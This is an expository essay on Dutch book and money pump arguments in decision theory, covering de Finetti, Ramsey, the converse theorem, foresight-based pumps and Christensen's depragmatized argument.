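# Money pump arguments and Dutch book arguments for probabilism

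## How a Dutch book and a money pump work

Philosophers use Dutch book arguments to defend the rule that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. They use money pump arguments to defend rules for preference, especially the rule that nobody should prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In both, the philosopher imagines someone who breaks the rule, then constructs a set of bets or trades, each acceptable to that person, that together lose her money whatever happens. Few people dispute the arithmetic, but philosophers disagree about whether the certain loss reveals a fault in the person's beliefs, a fault in her preferences, or no fault at all.

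Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument completely independently, Gillies concludes in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in Cambridge in 1926, but it was published only in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti, in Italy, had a complete exposition of his theory by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. The name came later, and its origin is obscure. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek finds "dutch book" in the literature by 1955, as bookmakers' slang for a losing book, and treats the story about canny Dutch merchants as speculation.

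### Credences and betting prices

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number that is normally between 0 and 1. Someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 has credence 1 in it, and most people have credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Two people can have very different credences about tomorrow's rain without either violating these laws. The thesis describes an ideal for agents who never miss a logical consequence.

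De Finetti defined the probability of an event as the price that a bookmaker fixes as fair for a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise (Flaminio, 2021, *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*). Similarly, an agent's betting price for a proposition is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. A credence of 0.3 in rain corresponds to a betting price of 30 cents.

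The agent must be ready to take either side of the bet. Gillies describes a psychologist, Ms A, who wants to measure how strongly Mr B believes that some event will happen. Mr B names a number q before Ms A chooses the stake S, which may be positive or negative. Mr B pays her q times S and receives S if the event happens. If the stake is negative, the payments run the other way, so he is in effect selling the bet. He would name a low figure if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he doesn't know which he will be doing, he has to name the figure he believes in. De Finetti used to collect such figures from his students for Italian football matches.

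Money is an imperfect measure of stakes. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly pay more than the expected value of a chance to get it. Ramsey therefore measured stakes in utility, which is how much the agent values an outcome, while de Finetti, in his early work, used money. Gillies also prefers money, in sums too small to harm people but large enough to make them think carefully. Textbook examples usually assume that the agent values every extra dollar equally.

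### The Dutch Book theorem

The laws of probability, in the form that matters here, are three axioms:

- Non-negativity: P(X) ≥ 0 for every proposition X.
- Normalization: P(T) = 1 for every tautology T, that is, every proposition true by logic alone, such as "it will rain or it will not".
- Finite additivity: P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) whenever X and Y cannot both be true.

Credences that violate any of these axioms are called incoherent. De Finetti instead used the word for credences open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. By the Dutch Book theorem, if an agent's betting prices violate the axioms, there is a Dutch book against her at those prices. The proof treats each axiom separately.

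Suppose an agent's betting price for X is minus 20 cents. She is then willing to sell a bet on X for minus 20 cents, which means paying someone 20 cents to take it. She loses 20 cents if X is false and $1.20 if X is true. Or suppose her price for a tautology is 90 cents. She will sell a bet on it for 90 cents and must then pay out $1, so she loses 10 cents. If her price were $1.10, she would buy the bet for $1.10 and get back $1, again losing 10 cents.

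Additivity takes three bets. Let h and k be propositions that cannot both be true, say that one team wins the league this year and that a rival team does. An agent has credence 0.3 in h, 0.3 in k and 0.5 in "h or k", where additivity calls for 0.6. At her own prices she is willing to buy a bet on h and a bet on k for 30 cents each, and to sell a bet on "h or k" for 50 cents. Her results, in cents, are these:

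| What happens | Bet on h (bought at 30) | Bet on k (bought at 30) | Bet on "h or k" (sold at 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | +70 | −30 | −50 | −10 |
| k is true | −30 | +70 | −50 | −10 |
| Neither is true | −30 | −30 | +50 | −10 |

She pays 60 cents and receives 50, and she cannot win back the difference because she owes any dollar she wins on h or on k to the holder of the bet on "h or k". If her credence in "h or k" were too high, at 0.7, she would also lose 10 cents on the same three bets with buying and selling reversed. The argument relies on the package principle to get from her accepting each bet singly to her accepting all three together. This principle is the assumption that several bets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone.

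*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the blog M-Phi, presents a geometrical version of de Finetti's general method for finding the losing bets. The method represents the agent's credences as a point, here (0.3, 0.3, 0.5). It also represents each way things could turn out as a point, with 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. This gives (1, 0, 1) if h is true, (0, 1, 1) if k is, and (0, 0, 0) if neither is. The credences that obey the axioms are exactly the weighted averages of these points, which form a triangle in this example. The agent's credences lie off the triangle, and the nearest point on it is about (0.267, 0.267, 0.533). Subtracting that point from her credences gives roughly (0.033, 0.033, −0.033). These are the stakes of a Dutch book in which she buys equal bets on h and on k and sells a bet of the same size on "h or k". Multiplying the stakes by thirty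 gives the bets in the table.

No norm follows from this mathematics alone. Hájek lays out the further steps. An agent's credences match her betting prices. If those prices violate the axioms, there is a Dutch book at those prices. If there is a Dutch book, a bookie could make her lose whatever happens, and anyone open to such a loss is irrational. The bookie need not be clever or ill-disposed, since he could sell her the same bets by accident. A bookie who knew which team would win could take money from anyone, coherent or not, but he would be relying on the actual outcome, whereas the bets in the table lose the agent money in every case. For these arguments, an agent is exploitable only if someone who knows no more than she does could set up the loss.

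### The converse theorem and why the argument needs it

So far the argument covers only agents who violate the probability axioms. If agents who obey the axioms could be exploited too, the threat of a sure loss would give no one a reason to obey them. Hájek compares this to the fact that everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule, because people who follow it die too.

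The Converse Dutch Book theorem closes this gap by establishing that no Dutch book exists against betting prices that obey the laws of probability. Ramsey asserted this in a passing remark about consistency, but no proof by him survives. Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, observes that the result is easy to show by considering expectations, and the proof is short for finitely many bets.

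Take bets on propositions X₁ to Xₙ, at prices set by a probability function P, with stakes S₁ to Sₙ. A negative stake marks a bet that the agent sells. The propositions divide the possibilities into finitely many cases, according to which of them are true. In any one case the agent's net payoff is

S₁(w₁ − P(X₁)) + … + Sₙ(wₙ − P(Xₙ)),

where w₁ is 1 if X₁ is true in that case and 0 if it is false, and so on for the rest. Now take the average of this payoff over all the cases, weighting each case by its probability. By non-negativity no weight is below zero, and by normalization and additivity the weights add up to 1. By additivity again, the average of w₁ is the total probability of the cases in which X₁ is true, which is just P(X₁). Every bracket therefore averages to zero, and so does the whole sum. But an average of nothing except losses would itself be a loss. So there is at least one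 case in which the agent does not lose.

In the example, with 0.6 in place of 0.5, the agent sells the bet on "h or k" for 60 cents, exactly what she paid for the other two, so she breaks even in all three cases. Other combinations of bets at these prices can lose money, but none guarantees a loss. If she buys only the bet on h, she gains 70 cents with probability 0.3 and loses 30 cents with probability 0.7, so her expected gain is 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 30 = 0.

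Two 1955 papers share the credit for the converse. In *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, Kemeny (1955) proved that the probability axioms are necessary and sufficient for degrees of confirmation to form a set of fair betting quotients. A degree of confirmation is the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence, and a betting quotient is a betting price per dollar of stake. The "necessary" half is the Dutch Book theorem, and the "sufficient" half is its converse. Critics had attacked the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for laying down the axioms without justification, and Kemeny wanted to repair this weakness in Carnap's work.

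Lehman (1955), in *On confirmation and rational betting*, also looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for a book not to be "dutch". His functions assign to each pair of sentences, a hypothesis and the evidence, the rate at which a bettor would bet on the hypothesis if he knew the evidence. Lehman acknowledged that de Finetti's work already contained the essentials of his first theorem. Kemeny had presented most of his paper at a conference in May 1953 and learned afterwards that Lehman had reached a similar result independently.

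Abner Shimony's paper of the same year set a stricter standard. It kept de Finetti's requirement that no set of bets lose in every case, and added that no set of bets may lose in some case while winning in none. Hacking (1968) quotes the definition in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence*. Under it, betting rates fail if there are stakes at which the bettor "can at best lose nothing" and may suffer a loss. Kemeny called Shimony's standard strict fairness, but it is now usually called strict coherence.

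Flaminio gives a simple case that separates the two standards. A bookmaker sets a price of 0 on an event that might happen, so a gambler pays nothing for a bet that returns $1 if it does. The bookmaker loses $1 if the event happens and gains nothing if it doesn't, yet his price satisfies all three axioms. To exclude this price, one must add the requirement that no possible event has probability 0. Kemeny proved that adding a single axiom, which he called "highly controversial", is necessary and sufficient to meet Shimony's criterion.

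If credences obey the three axioms, no book can guarantee a loss, and this converse theorem is enough to answer the worry that everyone might be exploitable. The M-Phi post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states a stronger converse, which also excludes every book with a possible loss and no possible gain. Obeying the three axioms is not enough to make that version true, as the bet at price 0 shows.

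Even the weaker theorem holds only if the axioms match the definition of a sure loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out. If normalization covers only the tautologies of propositional logic, an agent can obey all three axioms, bet against "if b has F, then something has F", and lose for certain. If it covers all logical truths, she can still bet against "nothing is both red and green all over". If it covers every necessary truth, she can still bet against a contingent truth that everyone knows. The proof above shows that the axioms and the definition match when a sure loss is one that occurs in every case over which the probabilities add up to 1.

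Kemeny and Lehman both considered only finitely many bets, and this restriction is just as important. In a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, an agent could be certain that some ticket will win but have credence 0 in each ticket. She can satisfy all three axioms, and no finite set of bets can then guarantee her a loss. But if she sells a $1 bet on every ticket for nothing, she must pay out $1 on the winner. Her credences violate countable additivity, which extends the additivity axiom to infinite lists of propositions. Ernest Adams proved a Dutch Book theorem for countable additivity in 1962. It is a further question whether a guaranteed loss from infinitely many bets counts against an agent in the way that a guaranteed loss from three bets does.

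### The money pump

The money pump requires no probabilities. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave the first example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* with payments of $20. A dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the higher rank is worth a slightly lower salary. But she prefers C to A because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh the difference in rank, so her preferences are cyclic.

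She starts with A. She pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, which she prefers. She then pays him another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now holds the contract she began with and is $60 poorer. Since her preferences have not changed, the dean can begin again.

Gustafsson assumes that if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, she does so by some margin, and so would give up some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to have X instead of Y. This answers the objection that she could simply prefer never to pay for anything. Given the assumption, the pump needs only one payment. She trades A for C and C for B without charge, then pays a small sum to trade B for A, which she could have kept for free.

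Gustafsson concedes that this form of the scheme has a weakness. He holds that a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows in advance what offers are coming, because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. But an agent who knows about the offers can reason backwards. Once she held B she would pay to return to A, so trading C for B would leave her with A less the payment. If she prefers C to that, she stops at C and has paid nothing. Gustafsson constructs other pumps intended to work even on agents who look ahead. He also doubts that the 1955 example was meant to show that the candidate pays for what she could have kept. It may have been meant to show only that she would regret whichever post she chose, because she prefers another to it. The example does not show that people without cyclic preferences are safe from such schemes. That would take a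 separate result, as it did for credences.

The two arguments look similar. The bettor violates additivity, and the candidate violates the rule against cycles. Each finds every offer acceptable on its own. For example, 30 cents is the bettor's own price for a bet on h, and the candidate prefers C to A. Yet together the offers leave each of them certain to be worse off. Gustafsson counts Dutch book arguments as money pump arguments for the laws of probability, and Hájek relates both to what economists call arbitrage, a profit without risk.

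The Dutch book and the money pump differ in timing and in why the loss is certain. The Dutch book is synchronic because the bettor can make all three bets at once, and her loss is certain because she loses 10 cents whether h, k or neither is true. The money pump is diachronic because the candidate makes her trades one after another. Her loss depends only on her preferences staying the same while the dean keeps making offers, not on any uncertain event.

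## The view that both arguments need the same assumption about combined offers

The two arguments defend different norms, and neither theorem supports the other's norm, although Gustafsson classes Dutch books as money pump arguments about credences. The candidate with cyclic preferences over three contracts may have coherent credences about the league, and the bettor who underprices "h or k" may rank every contract a dean could offer without a cycle.

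Only the Dutch book argument needs a link from credences to betting prices, because the preferences in a money pump argument bear directly on choices. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, finds a difficulty in that link. Someone with credence 0.3 in rain is usually said to treat 30 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, because her expected gain at that price is zero. This explanation assumes that she maximizes expected utility, and expected-utility theory assumes that her credences obey the probability axioms. So the explanation may be unavailable for agents whose credences violate the axioms, and the Dutch book argument is about those agents. The bookie also has to know the agent's credences to choose his bets, so if he is to know no more than she does, she must know them too.

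### Schick's objection

Frederic Schick argued in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) that both arguments fail because both assume the package principle, which he called value additivity. Armendt, in "Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory" (1993), finds the objection to the Dutch book argument in a 1978 paper by Henry Kyburg, and thinks the argument deserves more attention than most of its critics allow.

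The bettor who prices h at 30 cents, k at 30 cents and "h or k" at 50 considers each of the three bets fair, so each has a net value of zero to her. The package principle implies that the three together are also worth zero to her, so she has no reason to refuse them. But she can add up the payoffs and see that the three bets together lose her 10 cents in every case. Schick allows her to hold that each bet is fair and that the set is worth minus 10 cents, so she can keep her credences and turn down the set. She might still buy only the bets on h and on k, an ordinary gamble in which she gains 40 cents if either team wins the league and loses 60 if neither does.

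The candidate in the 1955 pump can respond the same way. She values each exchange enough to pay $20 for it. If the value of the three exchanges were the sum of their separate values, making all three would be a gain, but they bring her back to contract A with $60 less. So nobody can consistently combine cyclic preferences, the package principle and a preference for more money over less. Defenders of the money pump argument reject the cyclic preferences, while Schick rejects the package principle. After a trade or two, the candidate can notice where the dean is leading her and stop trading, without revising any of her three preferences.

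Rabinowicz denies that an agent makes a logical mistake if she values a set of bets at less than the sum of their individual values. He sees nothing suspicious in values that don't add up. For example, someone who finds a knife handier than a fork would still do better with one of each than with a pair of knives. This reasoning is less convincing for bets than for cutlery, because owning a knife changes what one can do with a fork, whereas a dollar won on h is worth the same whether or not the bettor has also bet on k, at least if she values every extra dollar equally.

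Schick's objection also doesn't apply to every law of probability. An agent who prices a $1 bet on a tautology at 90 cents loses 10 cents by selling it, and with only one bet there are no separate values to add together. Rabinowicz accepts this but notes that the bet exploits only someone who fails to recognize the tautology or doesn't mind losing money. An agent with a negative betting price also loses on a single bet. So of the three axioms, only additivity has a Dutch book argument that depends on the package principle. In the 1955 pump, no single exchange is a loss, because each one is an improvement by the candidate's own ranking.

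### Foresight and persistent offers

The candidate also seems able to avoid the pump for a reason unrelated to adding values. If she knows what offers are coming and reasons backwards, she makes one trade and stops at C, so she never pays to get back the contract she began with. A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, raises the related objection that the agent in the ordinary pump treats every choice as her last.

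*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) introduced a pump that works on an agent who looks ahead. If she refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) simplifies the pump to exactly three rounds and one payment. The candidate starts with A. Whenever she holds A, the dean offers her C for it. Whenever she holds C, he offers B, and whenever she holds B, he offers to return A for $20. She knows all this in advance.

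The table works backward from the last round to the first. The last two columns show the contract she will end up with, given what she will do in any later rounds.

| Round | She holds | Final result if she trades now | Final result if she refuses now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A less $20 | B |
| 3 | C | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | A |
| 2 | C | A less $20 | B |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | A less $20 | B |

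In every row she prefers the result of trading. In round 3 this follows directly from her preferences. In round 2, if she holds C, trading gets her B and then A less $20, while refusing gets her B in round 3. She prefers A less $20 to B, so she trades. If she still holds A in round 2, trading leads to B and refusing leads to C, so she trades. In round 1, therefore, trading leads to A less $20 and refusing leads to B, so she trades. She makes all three trades knowing where they lead, and pays $20 for the contract she began with. Rabinowicz reports that the result holds for cycles of any length and for any number of full rounds, as long as the payments never reverse her preferences.

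Gustafsson and Rabinowicz acknowledge a weak point in this reasoning. The candidate can hold A in round 2 only if she refused the first offer, and according to the table, that refusal was irrational. Someone who has just acted irrationally has less reason to trust herself to act rationally next time. If she expects to act irrationally later, refusing now may be better than trading.

Their replacement, the Upfront Money Pump, avoids the problem. The dean first invites the candidate to pay $20 and keep A. If she declines, he offers B in exchange for A, and if she declines that, he offers C in exchange for A. The offers end once she accepts one. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. She would accept the second, because she prefers B to the C she would otherwise end up with. She therefore expects to end up with B if she declines the first offer, and she pays the $20 because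 she prefers A less $20 to B.

To defend this answer, suppose that declining the first offer were rational. She would then still trust herself to choose rationally at the second. If declining B were rational too, she would go on to take C, which she likes less than B, so declining B cannot be rational. She would therefore take B, which she likes less than A minus $20, so declining the first offer wasn't rational after all. The argument never assumes that she would choose rationally after a mistake.

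She makes only one trade in this pump, so Schick's objection to adding up the values of several trades doesn't apply. But she would still avoid the loss if she could choose her whole plan at the start, since she would never pick A minus $20 when she could have A.

### The persistent bookie

Bets spread over time raise the same question about foresight, and Skyrms (1993) had already answered it in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* with a persistent bookie. Skyrms's case concerned rules for revising credences on new evidence. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rabinowicz adapts it to an agent who distrusts her future opinions.

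Suppose the agent fears that something like brainwashing will make her too sceptical about a proposition X by Friday. Let E be the possibility that her credence in X on Friday is 1/2 or lower. On Monday, her credence in E is 1/5, and her credence in X given E is 3/4. A bookie sells her two bets that day. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if E is true. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if X is true, but he cancels the bet and refunds the price if E is false. On Friday, if E is true, he offers her $10 for a bet that pays him $20 if X is true. Each offer is fair or better by her credences when he makes it.

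If E is false, she loses $1 on the first bet and nothing else happens. If E is true, she gains $4 on the first bet but loses $5 by buying a bet on X for $15 and selling one like it for $10. Either way, she loses $1 overall.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that she would foresee this and refuse Monday's bets. Skyrms replies that the bookie can still make Friday's offer. If he will make it regardless, she knows that she will accept it if E is true. By her Monday credences, E has a 1/5 chance of being true, and the sale has an expected loss of $5 if it is. Refusing Monday's bets therefore leaves her with an expected loss of $1, no better than the certain loss of $1. If the bookie adds 10 cents for every bet she accepts, taking Monday's two bets improves her position by 20 cents whatever she does on Friday. She therefore takes them, and ends up losing 70 cents if E is true and 80 cents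 if it is false.

The bookie also has reason to go through with the Friday trade. If he started with her credences and revised them by the standard rule on learning E, he would value the bet at $15, and he can buy it for $10. This agent does not have to reason backwards, because accepting on Monday is better for her whatever she does later. In the persistent pump, the first trade is worth making only because of the trades that will follow it.

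### Whether the pumped agent makes a bad choice

Levi (2002), in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, denies that such schemes expose any irrationality. The bettor who accepts three bets at once has chosen an option worse than another available to her, since refusing them all would have left her better off in every case. The candidate facing the persistent dean never does so, because refusing all three trades is never one of her options. In round 1 she can accept or refuse the first trade, but she can only predict, not decide, what she will do in rounds 2 and 3. In passages that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi grants that the dean can "tax" her for her cyclic preferences. But changing one's preferences to avoid a tax is like deciding that the grapes one can't reach are sour, and minimal rationality doesn't require that.

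Gustafsson replies to objections of this kind that paying the dean may well be reasonable for someone with her preferences. His argument is aimed at the preferences themselves, since they are why she can't rely on her later self to keep A.

Rabinowicz concedes Levi's description of the pump but changes the case. In his version, the candidate could decide on the whole sequence of trades at the start, and would stick to her decision, but she takes each offer as it comes. She can now refuse every offer, as the bettor can, but both overlook this option because they decide piecemeal. If either of them considered the offers together, she would see that refusing them all is better than accepting them all. Both arguments therefore support only the conditional advice that an agent who is going to decide on offers one by one had better have coherent credences and acyclic preferences. Rabinowicz calls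 such requirements "safeguards of a disunified mind".

Levi's later answer, as Rabinowicz reports it, was that ignoring an available option is irrational in itself. Both arguments would then fail, because the fault would lie entirely in deciding piecemeal. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since people almost never consider every option. He suggests a milder rule, that anyone who considers an action should also consider at least one available action that is better in every case, if there is one. The piecemeal bettor obeys this rule. She considers only whether to take each bet, never whether to accept them all, so the rule doesn't require her to consider refusing them all.

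Rabinowicz has the stronger argument on this point, but on his view the schemes prove less than their inventors wanted. An agent who reliably considered offers together could keep her incoherent credences or cyclic preferences and still avoid losing to these multi-offer schemes. Rabinowicz thinks there is a strong case for treating the probability axioms and transitive preference as requirements of rationality, but that it has to rest on other grounds. He also reverses Levi's ranking of the two kinds of scheme. Considering three bets together is easy when they are all offered at once, and ignoring two of them while judging the third takes what he calls "artificial blinkers". Binding oneself months ahead is hard and sometimes impossible, so the advice matters more for offers spread over time.

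### A single choice from all three options

Levi had a different reason for rejecting cyclic preferences, one that requires no series of offers. Suppose the dean lays all three contracts on his desk and tells the candidate to pick one. Whichever she picks, she prefers another, so Levi concludes that she cannot choose rationally. Foresight doesn't help her, because there are no later offers. Gustafsson (2013) made a similar argument, which Levy (2014) sets out in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. On this account, the candidate's losses to the dean are only a symptom of preferences that leave her without a stable choice.

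The single-choice argument does not use the package principle, but it makes another assumption about parts and wholes. It assumes that preferences between pairs of options determine what an agent may choose from all three. Levy denies this, using an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, but cultured to choose Rome over the mountains. He can happily go to Rome when offered all three.

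Levy agrees that Maurice may have no cycle, because staying at home instead of climbing may be a different option from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. But if such redescription were always allowed, no preferences could count as cyclic, so there must be cases in which the agent has to treat the two descriptions as equivalent. Even then, she may prefer C to A when only those two are on offer, but not when B is also available. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that it doesn't matter which option she takes, since she will prefer another to it. According to Levy, this begs the question, because Gustafsson judges her choice among all three options by her preferences between pairs.

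Piper (2014) raises a different objection in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*. Piper argues that if the candidate makes only one choice, the contract she picks is by that fact the one she most prefers, so it takes several choices over time to display a cycle. This argument holds only if preferences are nothing more than what choices reveal. If preferences are states of mind, she can have all three preferences in the cycle at once, before choosing anything.

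Rabinowicz calls a cycle "vicious" if none of its options is worth choosing when all are available, and "benign" if at least one is. Levi's argument assumes that every cycle is vicious. Gustafsson describes a rule under which the candidate's cycle would be benign. The rule excludes an option only if she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she ranks below it. It permits A, B and C, but excludes A less $20, because B is the only option she ranks below A less $20, and she prefers A to both.

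However, a benign cycle does not protect the candidate from the persistent dean. In each round she is in effect choosing between two final results, never among all three contracts, so her pairwise preferences are enough to make her accept every trade. If agents decide on each offer as it comes, the persistent pump therefore works even against those whom the single-choice argument does not show to be irrational.

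## The view that a sure loss reveals inconsistent beliefs or preferences

Ramsey criticized incoherent credences on other grounds before he mentioned the betting loss. After setting out axioms for preference in "Truth and Probability", he claimed that anyone whose credences broke the laws of probability would also break the laws of preference, including transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. Such a person would choose differently according to "the precise form in which the options were offered him", and Ramsey called this absurd. He then added that a cunning bettor could make a book against this person.

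The bettor who prices h at 30 cents, k at 30 cents and "h or k" at 50 cents shows what Ramsey had in mind. The bets on h and k together pay $1 if either team wins the league and nothing otherwise, and so does the single bet on "h or k". If she adds up her prices, she values the pair at 60 cents, so she prefers the pair to 55 cents, and 55 cents to the single bet. Transitivity then requires her to prefer the pair to the single bet. If she notices that the two pay the same and is indifferent between them, her preferences are not transitive. If she does prefer the pair, her choice depends on how the payoffs are described.

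Skyrms draws on this part of Ramsey's passage when he describes the laws of probability as "conditions for the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt, who credits Skyrms, says that an agent has "divided-mind inconsistency" if she gives the same thing two different evaluations at the same time and both guide her choices. The bookie profits from the difference. In "Why Conditionalize?" (1999), David Lewis likewise holds that an agent open to a Dutch book has contradictory opinions about the expected value of the same transaction, and that this is irrational whether or not it is risky.

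If this view is right, it doesn't matter that clever bookies are rare or that people can refuse to bet. Armendt replies that such objections apply only to the betting story, not to the situation it illustrates. He also denies that the reason to avoid divided-mind inconsistency is that avoiding it is beneficial. A large enough reward could make it worth being inconsistent, but the inconsistency would still be a flaw. The flaw may be small, and the person who has it need not be confused or blameworthy. Hájek has doubts about reading the argument this way.

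The diagnosis of inconsistency fits some of the axioms better than others. A bet that pays $1 if a tautology is true is in effect a gift of $1, so an agent who prices it at 90 cents values the same dollar in two ways. An agent with a negative betting price will pay someone to take a bet on which she can only lose. This is plainly a mistake, but it is harder to identify one thing that she has valued in two ways. Armendt discusses the similar case of a price above $1 and concedes that more than consistency may be involved.

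A bettor who violates additivity contradicts herself only if she values the pair of bets at the sum of her two prices, as the package principle requires. Armendt accepts that consistency alone doesn't require this, but he asks why she would value the pair at less. Perhaps losing both bets would bother her more than the two losses would separately. If so, doubling the stake on a single bet should bother her in the same way, yet she has already accepted the same price per dollar for every stake. Her real objection is then to representing a belief by a betting price. This reply doesn't cover the bettor whose credence in "h or k" is 0.7, who would have to value the pair at more than the sum of her two prices. Armendt says only that plausible examples of this are harder to find.

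### Christensen's objection

David Christensen agrees that the loss is a symptom, but he denies that the underlying fault is in the agent's preferences. In "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991), he uses the example of "Bayesian Thought Police" to illustrate that a penalty can't by itself show that a belief is defective. If such police punished people for incoherent credences, everyone would have a practical reason to be coherent, but the punishment would not reveal anything wrong with the beliefs.

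Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, considers the view that a sure loss reveals inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone is more confident of P than of "P or Q". She might, for example, be more confident that one team will win the league than that either it or its rival will. This could be a fault in her preferences only if having a credence consisted at least partly in having certain preferences. De Finetti did define credences by betting preferences, because he thought that a magnitude has no meaning without a way to measure it. Christensen replies that most philosophers no longer define length, temperature, pain or belief in this way.

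A more modern view is that a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects. High confidence in P might then partly consist in being willing to pay a lot for a prize that depends on P. But by the same reasoning, high confidence in P would also partly consist in high confidence in "P or Q". Probabilism is interesting only because this connection between beliefs can fail, since otherwise nobody could violate probabilism. Christensen sees no reason to think the connection between beliefs and preferences can't fail too.

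A defender could retreat to the claim that incoherent credences would produce inconsistent preferences under ideal conditions. Christensen replies by imagining beings that have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them considered P more likely than "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, and it would be strained to blame the preferences it might have had. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, makes such beings easier to imagine by pointing out that a person can gradually stop caring about things. Nothing suggests that someone who no longer cared about anything would lose all their beliefs.

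Ramsey and Armendt could reply that they are concerned with beliefs only as guides to action. Christensen thinks there is no separate belief state that only guides action. The same confidence that there is an intruder in the house makes someone afraid, makes him say he hears a stranger, and would make him bet on it.

The example of the beings without preferences is convincing for P and "P or Q", because P can't be true unless "P or Q" is. It is less convincing for additivity. If such a being had credences of 0.3 in each of two mutually exclusive propositions, h and k, and 0.5 in "h or k", it would rank the three propositions in a sensible order, and someone who didn't already accept additivity might see nothing wrong. Christensen therefore still needs an argument for additivity, and he thinks the Dutch book can provide one.

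### The depragmatized argument

Christensen replaces the definition of credences by preferences with a claim about justification. A credence of 2/3 in P "sanctions as fair" a bet at two to one, meaning that it justifies the agent in considering the bet fair, whether or not she actually does. The argument then has four premises:

1. If an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at odds matching those credences guarantees her a loss.
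2. Her credences sanction as fair bets at the odds that match them.
3. If a set of odds allows a guaranteed loss, that set is defective.
4. If her credences sanction each of a set of odds, and the set is defective, then her credences are defective.

It follows that incoherent credences are defective. The first premise is the Dutch Book theorem, and the other three rest on intuition.

In the 1996 version, credences sanctioned odds only "other things being equal", because a sensible person may dislike risk or need her last dollar. Susan Vineberg objected in a 1998 conference paper that this made the notion of sanctioning vague. Patrick Maher's "Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments" (1997) objected that the odds might be defective only because other things are not equal, in which case the beliefs need not be at fault.

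Christensen accepted this criticism, along with Maher's related point that one bet can change the value of another. Someone who values a roast duck highly may care much less about a second, so two bets with ducks as prizes could each be fair alone but a bad deal together, without any fault in the agent's beliefs.

His revised argument therefore applies only to what he calls simple agents, who care only about money and value every extra dollar equally. A simple agent whose credence in P is 2/3 should consider it fair to win $1 if P is true and lose $2 if it is false. The phrase "other things being equal" is no longer necessary, because no bet changes the value of the money at stake in another. For these agents, the revision answers both the charge of vagueness and Maher's point about unequal conditions.

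Since nobody is a simple agent, a referee asked why the conclusion shouldn't be only that simple agents ought to avoid incoherent credences. Christensen replies that the simple agent's preferences make the defect in those credences easy to see, and that there is no reason to think they create it. The same credences would therefore be defective in someone with complicated values or none. This reply is plausible if the defect is in the beliefs, but it gives critics who think the defect consists in valuing bets inconsistently little reason to change their minds.

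In his 2004 book *Putting Logic in its Place*, Christensen kept the simple agents but called the set of bets defective, whereas the earlier versions had called the odds defective. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits the book with turning the Dutch book argument into a plausible argument about belief. The change makes the third premise easier to accept, since a set of bets that is certain to lose a simple agent money is bad by that agent's own standards. It doesn't help with the fourth premise, which still has to connect a defect in the bets taken together to the credences that sanctioned each bet individually.

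Maher's other objection was about that step. By his reconstruction, the argument works only if credences that sanction each of two bets as fair also sanction the two bets combined. He asked how anyone could defend this without assuming additivity, which the argument is supposed to establish. Christensen answers that his argument doesn't include Maher's principle, though he recognizes that his fourth premise raises a similar question. He thinks the premise draws on a general sense that beliefs should fit together and would appeal to people with no opinion about additivity.

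Restricting the argument to simple agents helps, because the bettor can no longer explain her valuations by her bus fare or a surplus of ducks. To escape the loss, she has to say that a bet on k is worth 30 cents to her on its own but only 20 cents once she holds the bet on h, although neither her credence in k nor the value of a dollar has changed. This is awkward but not contradictory, and Christensen doesn't claim to have a knockdown argument.

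The second premise is weaker than it looks. Consider an agent who has credence 1/3 in P and 1/3 in not-P. If her fair price for a $1 bet on each is 33 cents, she will sell both bets for a total of about 67 cents and must then pay out $1. But suppose she values a bet on P by weighting each possible result by her credence in it. If she buys the bet for 50 cents, she gains 50 cents if P is true and loses 50 cents if it is false. Her credences in P and not-P are equal, so she considers that price fair. The same goes for a bet on not-P, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her at these prices.

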